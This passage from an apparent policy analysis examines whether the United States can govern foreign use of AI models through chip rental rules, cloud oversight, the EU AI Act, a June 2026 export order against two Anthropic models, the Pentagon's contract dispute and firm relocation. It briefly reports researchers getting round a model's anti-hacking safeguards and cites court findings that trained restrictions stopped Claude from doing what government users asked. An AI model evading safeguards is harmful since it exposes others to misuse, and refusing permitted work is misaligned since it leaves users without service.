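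In November, without waiting for the Senate, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting round its chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It does not classify the rental itself as an export. A data centre that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence, even if it has had the chips for years. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

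"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's peak speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting the work between sites. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users.

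Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old exemption for rented computing but does not entirely overturn it. Customers from countries that are not on the list can still rent any amount, and customers from listed countries can still rent up to the threshold. The rule appears to leave out data centres in the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. The Remote Access Security Act could cover those data centres too, because its definition depends on where the user is, not on whether the chip has crossed a border.

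This would probably not affect the lender. Its company is not from an arms-embargoed country and may need far fewer than 760 H100s to read loan applications.

### Cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries

Governments already make banks check for money laundering and airlines check passengers' identities. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose a similar role for companies that rent out computing power. These companies could protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify customers' identities, and cut off those who break the rules.

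Heim and colleagues think this is feasible because cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information when they bill customers and manage their hardware. With it, they could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing the job has used. More detailed checks, such as what data a customer trains on, would require access to the customer's code and data. A cloud company could therefore learn that the lender runs a language model around the clock without learning that the model issues loans.

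President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set out part of this scheme by directing the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two members of Congress introduced a weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026 (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The November rule revives some of the identification duty by requiring data centres to investigate whether companies or people in the listed countries own or control their customers. It does not require them to check whether a customer is breaking its own country's lending law.

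A requirement to report large training runs would not cover the lender either, because the lender trains nothing. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the main regimes that use computing thresholds, in the EU, the United States and Britain, and finds that none imposes a duty for running a model. Customers are also harder to identify when a model is being run than when it is being trained. A training run has one large customer and may last for months, whereas a model in use receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software.

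Ansari rates twenty methods of monitoring and controlling models in use and finds that fifteen have a technical basis in products already on the market. They are adequate only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate technical ability. That would cover most businesses, but the methods offer less assurance against a lender that hires skilled engineers to hide what it is doing.

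Heim and colleagues also warn that AI activity will move to places with less oversight unless many countries adopt their scheme. So rules for cloud companies might limit jurisdiction shopping by AI users but could encourage it among those who rent large amounts of computing power.

### Importing states can use the same suppliers

An importing state can also put pressure on foreign suppliers that want to sell to its residents. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The developer must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers outside the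 EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some of these duties affect what developers do elsewhere. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) gives the example of a US developer that trains a model on a pirate website run from Ukraine and then cannot sell its services in the EU. The example overstates what the law requires, because the restriction comes from a code of practice that developers join voluntarily. But the Act's own copyright duty is binding, and under the Act's preamble it applies wherever the training takes place.

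If the lender's own country were in the EU, the EU would have real power over the US developer and could use it without asking the US government. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models do not include refusing to issue loans without a human decision. The EU could add that duty, but the developer might apply it only to the version it sells in the EU.

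## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to stop foreigners from using two of its models. Until then officials had applied export controls on AI almost entirely to chips, and according to Rozenshtein had never enforced those controls against access to a model. The order is the clearest evidence so far on whether a home state can control the use of a model abroad. But it lasted only eighteen days and banned supply without regulating what customers did.

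### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

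At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or letting any foreign national use one, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

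Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone within hours because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but the practical difficulty was real. A network address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship, and a company in Chicago may have Canadian and Indian engineers working through one account. Anthropic could have obeyed a ban on customers in named countries with much less disruption in the United States.

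Negotiations began almost immediately. On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Lutnick and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were due at the G7 summit in Evian that week. Reuters expected they might discuss a deal there.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. These were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone.

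Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

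Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Commerce would therefore not have to prove a breach in court before acting. It could send another letter, and Anthropic would again have to decide within hours whether to comply.

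### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government soon obtained a similar result from another developer, OpenAI, without a public order. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. DW and Spencer Fane both report that the government requested this. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" and expected to release the model more widely within weeks, and the full launch followed in July.

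President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary process for such cases. Under it, developers may give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Spencer Fane says the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or government clearance for AI models.

After what happened to Anthropic, the process is hard to regard as fully voluntary. At a hearing in July, a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that the agency could restrict a model's distribution if they ignored the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, including concern about misuse. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its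 best product overnight has a strong incentive to accept an official request, whether or not the law supports it.

### Was access to the models an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. In June, Commerce used one to bar every foreign customer, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

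Lutnick cited two legal provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

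Mayer Brown accepts that Commerce had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. But it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, from a Canadian hospital to a Russian intelligence agency, regardless of country or purpose.

Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in a letter whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and told Congress that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

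The main dispute was over whether using a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein thought Commerce's authority was at least plausible on its face, but that its strength depended on what the department was controlling. A control on the weights would be easiest to defend, because the weights are clearly technology. Customers never receive the weights, so such a control would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some researchers who might be needed to fix the problem.

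Commerce might instead control what the model writes. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items, and working instructions for a cyberattack could arguably qualify. But most requests to a model have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein argued that to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

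Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of the technology or its source code. Fable 5 users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The essay also rejects the theory that Commerce was controlling the model's answers, because Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention their outputs.

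Commerce's best reply may be that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers that programmers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the machine-readable version that customers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good argument from the text of the rules, but it would be less persuasive as policy if distillation proved a much cheaper way to copy a product than reconstructing its code.

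Commerce's own record also counts against its claim that access is an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies had relied for years on BIS opinions exempting remote use of cloud software, and that those opinions were still on the agency's website. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to supply the power over remote access that Commerce lacked, and even BIS's November rule on rented chips did not classify the rental as an export. The claim looks like the weakest part of Commerce's case.

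The US government has other legal tools that cover services more clearly. Treasury sanctions against Russia already restrict certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But the emergency powers law behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers. The law also has no direct equivalent of the private letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic.

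No court ruled on whether the order was lawful before it ended. Legion LegalTech, a US company that built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case has been reported.

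US courts often dismiss challenges to orders that the government has already withdrawn, but they may still hear a case if the government could easily repeat the conduct. Lutnick's reservation of rights would help Legion argue that it could. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so a claim that Commerce went beyond the Act is especially important. Even a successful lawsuit would probably have taken longer than most customers could wait.

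### What customers could still use

The order applied to two models from one developer, Anthropic. Customers who lost access to them could still use Anthropic's older models, rival American models and Chinese models.

| Product | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | Available worldwide |
| Mythos 5 | Off for everyone | Approved US organisations only | Approved partners |
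| Anthropic's older models | Available | Available | Available |
| GPT-5.5 | Available | Available | Available |
| GPT-5.6 | Not yet released | Approved partners only | General launch |
| Chinese open-weight models | Available | Available | Available |

Anthropic found that three alternatives, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all identify the software flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the test covered only the reported flaws, not everything that Mythos 5 could do. Still, it suggests that the capability Commerce had objected to remained available in other products. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick about this possibility, including whether open-weight models offered the same capability.

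Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic because of an earlier dispute, in which the company refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on an assessment of the risks. Customers could avoid the order by choosing another American supplier, so the episode does not show what happens when a home state restricts all its developers at once.

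Commerce could order Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off because Anthropic controlled the servers that customers had to use. But nobody can switch off copies of an open-weight model that thousands of companies have already downloaded. Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions for this reason.

### Where did users go?

American companies' use of Chinese AI surged in June during the suspension, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, which cites Nikkei Asia. The Information heard from developers and executives who felt burned after building products on models such as Fable 5 and were becoming more interested in open-weight alternatives.

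The order was probably less important than its timing suggests. Quartz (2026) found that US companies on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch among hundreds of models, had sent more than 30 per cent of their traffic to Chinese models every week since 8 February, four months before the order. Traffic is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The Chinese models' share peaked at 46 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025.

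Chinese companies supplied OpenRouter's four most-used models in the week before 16 June, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that they supplied the top five by mid-July. This was a small increase in a lead they already had.

Price explains much of the shift. OpenRouter's analyst told Quartz that open-weight Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than leading American ones. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its work to Chinese models in response to rising fees, and its chief executive said this kept spending flat while usage grew. A company facing rising fees had reason to switch even if Commerce had not written to Anthropic.

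OpenRouter is also a poor guide to business as a whole, because its customers have chosen a service designed to make switching easy. Ramp, which provides company credit cards, has broader data. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, 6.1 per cent of the businesses paying for AI in Ramp's data used platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. These figures don't measure how much work businesses do on such platforms, and comparing January with July cannot isolate the effect of eighteen days in June.

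Many users of Fable 5 may have replaced it with another Anthropic model. In Ramp's July figures, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Opus 4.8 took 28 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models, more than any other model. Fable 5 was back on sale by then, and Willison thinks its cost had made it less popular. If so, much of Anthropic's business never depended on the model that Commerce withdrew. None of these figures measures how many people changed supplier because of the order, but the order probably sped up a move that was already under way.

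### What the order shows about control abroad

The United States clearly has the practical power on which the argument from concentration depends. It made Anthropic withdraw a product worldwide in a few hours, without help from any foreign government and before any court had considered whether the order was lawful. Customers who had bought access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it as well. The order worked because Anthropic's staff, assets and future business are in the United States, so officials only had to threaten the company there.

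Relocating would not have helped a foreign customer, because the order applied according to the user's nationality rather than location. The regulations count a company incorporated outside the United States as foreign. The lender's original company and its new one in the permissive state would therefore both have lost Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but both could have kept lending that evening with Opus 4.8.

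Even if Commerce had withdrawn every American model, it would not have been enforcing a rule about lending, because the cut-off applied to customers whether or not they obeyed their own country's law. A supplier that keeps a lender as a customer can monitor for prohibited uses or refuse particular requests. Once it cuts the lender off, it can do neither, and the lender may move to a provider that would never agree to such controls. Withdrawing a product therefore puts pressure on customers who need it, but for those with a good alternative, it moves their use outside the reach of US law.

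The legal grounds were narrow too. Lutnick cited threats to national security and the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. The government would need a very different argument to use the same provisions against automated consumer lending, job discrimination or most of the other conduct that might lead a company to move abroad.

A private letter is also a weak substitute for a general rule. A company deciding whether to relocate cannot account for restrictions it cannot know about, and Anthropic's competitors could not tell from the June letter which capabilities would lead to another one. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to individual companies. According to S&P Global's report of the hearing, BIS had not placed anyone on its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest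 gap since 2008. The agency had shown that it could act very quickly in one case, but it was not enforcing controls steadily enough to make relocation pointless.

The episode also did not show how dependent foreign users are on American AI in general. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies could have built essential systems around it, and all of them had older models to fall back on. A longer ban on every leading US model could have far more serious effects.

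Foreign governments and businesses drew conclusions from the ban even though it was short. The sudden withdrawal created uncertainty among US allies and weakened their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The first exemption went to US organisations, and when the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 access to its foreign partners. Austria proposed hosting Anthropic. Neil Shah, a technology analyst, told Fortune that the ban was "a great move for China", whose government has spent years reducing its dependence on American technology.

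Spencer Fane now advises businesses that rely on one frontier model to make their suppliers show they could switch to another. That is sensible protection against an outage or a sudden US government order. It also means more companies will have a replacement ready the next time the United States tries to use its control over a supplier, and some of those replacements will be foreign.

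## Do the providers' home states write protective rules, and can firms leave if they do?

When a few providers supply most frontier AI, their home state's laws, or lack of them, affect users in other jurisdictions too. The argument's third premise, that the home states have suitable rules and enforce them, currently looks weak for the United States. Lawmakers who wanted better rules or enforcement would also have to consider whether developers might leave.

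### What US law requires of frontier developers

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June executive order that set up voluntary early access to new models, covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. To address unlawful use, the order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This is a conduct rule, which exposes the person who gives the instruction to prosecution but does not require the model to refuse it.

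California and New York have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that also banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version it agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul left out the ban.

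California's definition of catastrophic risk comes closest to the idea of law-following AI. It includes the risk that a model acting without meaningful human oversight does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But the incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the lender's loans would cause far less harm than that. The developer also chooses how to reduce the risk. If it promises in its framework to train models to refuse such acts, California can enforce that promise, but the Act does not require the developer to make it.

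So none of these measures requires a model to refuse unlawful orders. Ordinary criminal law still applies to a developer that knowingly helps a customer commit a crime, but a developer with thousands of business customers rarely knows what each of them is doing. When an American model refuses a request, the reason is usually the developer's own policy, which the developer can change.

The federal government has tried to remove state rules. Ropes & Gray reports in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an executive order in December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs help from the courts or Congress. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit in which the developer xAI challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In early June 2026 members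 of both parties released a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

The Colorado case is the most relevant to the lender because the state's law was written to cover automated decisions, including those about loans. The law did not ban such decisions, but it was much closer to the rule the lender wants to escape than anything in California's or New York's frontier laws. The federal government went to court on the developer's side.

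### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A home state can also press a developer to place fewer limits on the use of its AI than the developer would choose. In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

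According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to supply its Claude models without the restrictions. The court pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

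The government had a serious concern, because armed forces that build a model into their systems need to know that it will work during an operation, and they have good reason not to let a supplier decide which operations it will support. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic answered that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

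The government used two procurement statutes, and two courts have reached opposite results. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court also noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic had no secret way into the systems that ran its government models.

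On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

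The evidence about refusals is weaker than it appears. In California, the government repeatedly cited an incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But the majority's broader point, that a trained restriction can fail a user at a bad moment, does not depend on that incident.

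Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear its appeal, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

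A clause that permits all lawful uses is compatible in principle with law-following AI, but the two can conflict when the agent and the official disagree about what the law allows. O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following agents in government above all, but if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer whose agents refuse orders they judge unlawful may give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it. The developer could reply that the Pentagon has no legitimate need for unlawful services, but an agent will sometimes wrongly refuse a lawful order, and the majority was worried about that kind of uncertainty.

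The Pentagon was negotiating over its own use of Claude and did not ask Anthropic to loosen the model it sells to a lender abroad. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon's business. But few developers would find that encouraging, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

### Does competition between states weaken their rules?

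Officials and developers often warn that strict rules will drive AI development elsewhere or let a rival state win. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. A month later OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The fear affects even modest measures. The executive order Trump signed in June was voluntary, and on 21 May he had called off the signing of an earlier version, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

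The warning that developers may leave deserves some weight, because a state that drives them out loses jobs, tax revenue, and much of its power over them. The argument from concentration depends on that power, so its supporters have a particular reason to care whether firms stay.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that if every state gives up its safeguards for fear of losing the AI race, they all become more vulnerable. Abiri calls the belief that nations must give up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and rejects the three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that speed makes a country more secure. On the first, Abiri notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

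Competition for developers can lead states to loosen their rules even when both would be better off keeping them strict. Suppose two states host all the developers, and each gets a benefit of 3 if both keep strict rules. If only one loosens its rules, developers move there, so it gets 4 and the strict state gets 1. If both loosen, no developer has a reason to move, and each state gets 2. Each state is better off loosening whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. But if developers rarely move and loosening alone brings only 2.5, a state does better to keep its rules as long as the other does. Whether states keep strict rules therefore depends heavily on how readily developers move and on what lawmakers believe about this.

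Abiri's evidence that the gap is shrinking also supports officials' worry about delay. If the lead is only two per cent, a few months' delay could lose it. Abiri can reply that such a fragile lead does not justify a permanent loss of safeguards, which seems right for safeguards that cause little delay. But the same evidence weakens the argument from concentration. If abilities spread from leading developers to their rivals within about a year, the lender will not have to wait long for an adequate model from a supplier outside US control.

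On the second assumption, Abiri draws mainly on environmental law, including a 2017 research review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Abiri also says that car emissions standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. Cars are an imperfect comparison, because a carmaker has to meet the standards of the countries where it sells and cannot escape them by moving a factory. An AI rule that applies to everyone who sells in a country is similarly hard to escape by relocating, but a rule that binds only the developers based there gives them a reason to leave.

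OpenAI's best-known threat to leave a jurisdiction came in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. The Act covers foreign sellers too, so OpenAI would have had to give up its European customers to escape it. Within days Altman said OpenAI had no plans to go. In 2025 OpenAI executives reportedly discussed moving out of California while the state's attorney general was examining the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI denied having any plan to move, and later reached an agreement with the attorney general and committed to stay. Neither threat led to a move, but a threat to leave can influence a regulator even if the company stays.

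### What would a US developer have to move?

Moving a developer's legal home is much easier than moving the developer. The table takes a US company that wants to become Austrian.

| What ties it to the United States | How hard it is to move | What US officials could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and headquarters | Cheap on paper | Tax it as a US company in many cases |
| Model weights | Quick to copy | Require an export licence first |
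| Researchers | Slow, and some would refuse to go | Regulate the offices that remain |
| Data centres | Years to replace | Apply US law to any that it still uses |
| New chips | Few alternatives to US designs | Restrict sales to it |
| American customers | Impossible to move | Set conditions for selling to them |

Computing power is probably the strongest of these ties. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Vienna would probably still train its models in places like Texas, where US officials could reach it. Long contracts also make it harder to leave. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud and announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in the United States. Moving its headquarters would not free a company from commitments like these, and its investors would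 want to know who would pay for replacement computing power.

The weights are the easiest part to move, since they are just a large file, and US developers already run copies of their models in foreign data centres. The general control on exporting weights is gone. BIS could still write to a single company, as it did in June, but a letter would not help if the weights had already left. The United States also has strong control over changes of ownership. The President can block a foreign takeover of a US company on national security grounds. If the old shareholders keep at least 80 per cent of a new foreign parent, US tax law generally still treats that parent as American.

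A developer could get around some of these obstacles by leaving gradually. It could train its next model abroad, hire new researchers there, and let its American offices shrink before moving its headquarters. The US government might not notice until the most valuable work was already being done elsewhere. But this would take years, and the developer would have to obey US law in the meantime. Moving this way would therefore be a poor response to an urgent restriction, but a plausible one to a rule the developer expected to be expensive for a decade.

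A developer's home can also change through acquisition. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a leading London laboratory became part of an American company while its researchers stayed where they were. The purchase was not an attempt to escape a rule, but it suggests that ownership may change more easily than location.

### Austria's proposal to host Anthropic

After the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). It did so because it was worried about Europe's dependence on American models, not because of strict American safety rules.

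Running Claude in an Austrian data centre would not have preserved Europeans' access, because the order bound Anthropic wherever its servers were. A European subsidiary would have fared little better as long as its American parent controlled it. For hosting to help, Anthropic would also have had to move its headquarters, senior staff and much of its computing power to Austria. Even then, it would have depended on American chips, and it could not have taken its newest models without a US licence while the order was in force.

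The proposal also fits badly with the usual picture of states competing to offer the weakest rules, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models are stricter than anything in US federal law. Anthropic already has to meet most of them to sell in the EU, so moving there would have added fairly little to its legal burden and might have given it some protection from sudden orders like the one in June. A developer could reasonably prefer strict rules that it can read in advance to loose ones that officials can override by letter. Anthropic still remains in San Francisco, and the controls that prompted the proposal ended on the day Abdullahi's report appeared.

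### Manus moves from China to Singapore

The company behind Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own, is the best-documented case of an AI company moving to another country. It is not a frontier developer. It built Manus largely on other companies' models, so it had no large stock of chips to move and should have been among the easiest AI businesses to relocate.

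Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. That summer it closed them, laid off staff in China and made Singapore its base. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), this let the company re-incorporate in Singapore and avoid US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms. Investors call this "Singapore-washing". The American Bazaar's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) explains that companies use it to avoid scrutiny from both Beijing and Washington.

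At first the move worked, and Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. But on 8 January, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal. In March the authorities barred Manus's co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the companies to undo it.

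Meta and Manus complied, although Manus was a Singaporean company and Meta an American one. They separated their operations in June, according to Quartz (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since 29 December, the date of the purchase (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By September Manus was independent and its founders were back in charge.

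Relocation therefore got the company around the US rule but not China's. The US restriction applied only if the company counted as Chinese, and once it had registered elsewhere it no longer did. China could keep the founders in the country wherever their company was registered. Meta also had a reason to avoid a fight with China, because Chinese businesses spend heavily on advertising with it. The United States would find it much harder to hold a developer's founders, although it has more control over the chips and data centres they would need.

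The Manus case gives only limited support to the idea that home states can keep AI companies under protective rules. China wanted to stop an American company from acquiring valuable technology and skilled people, and its order did nothing to protect Manus's users. China began investigating almost immediately after the companies announced the purchase, months after Manus had left China. If the founders had not sold to an American company, they might have stayed in Singapore undisturbed.

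Manus may yet move back towards China through a change of ownership. In June its early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, and The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) said that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. Its ownership was still unsettled in September, when China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described discussions that could make Tencent its largest shareholder.

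## How far do open-weight models escape their makers' home law?

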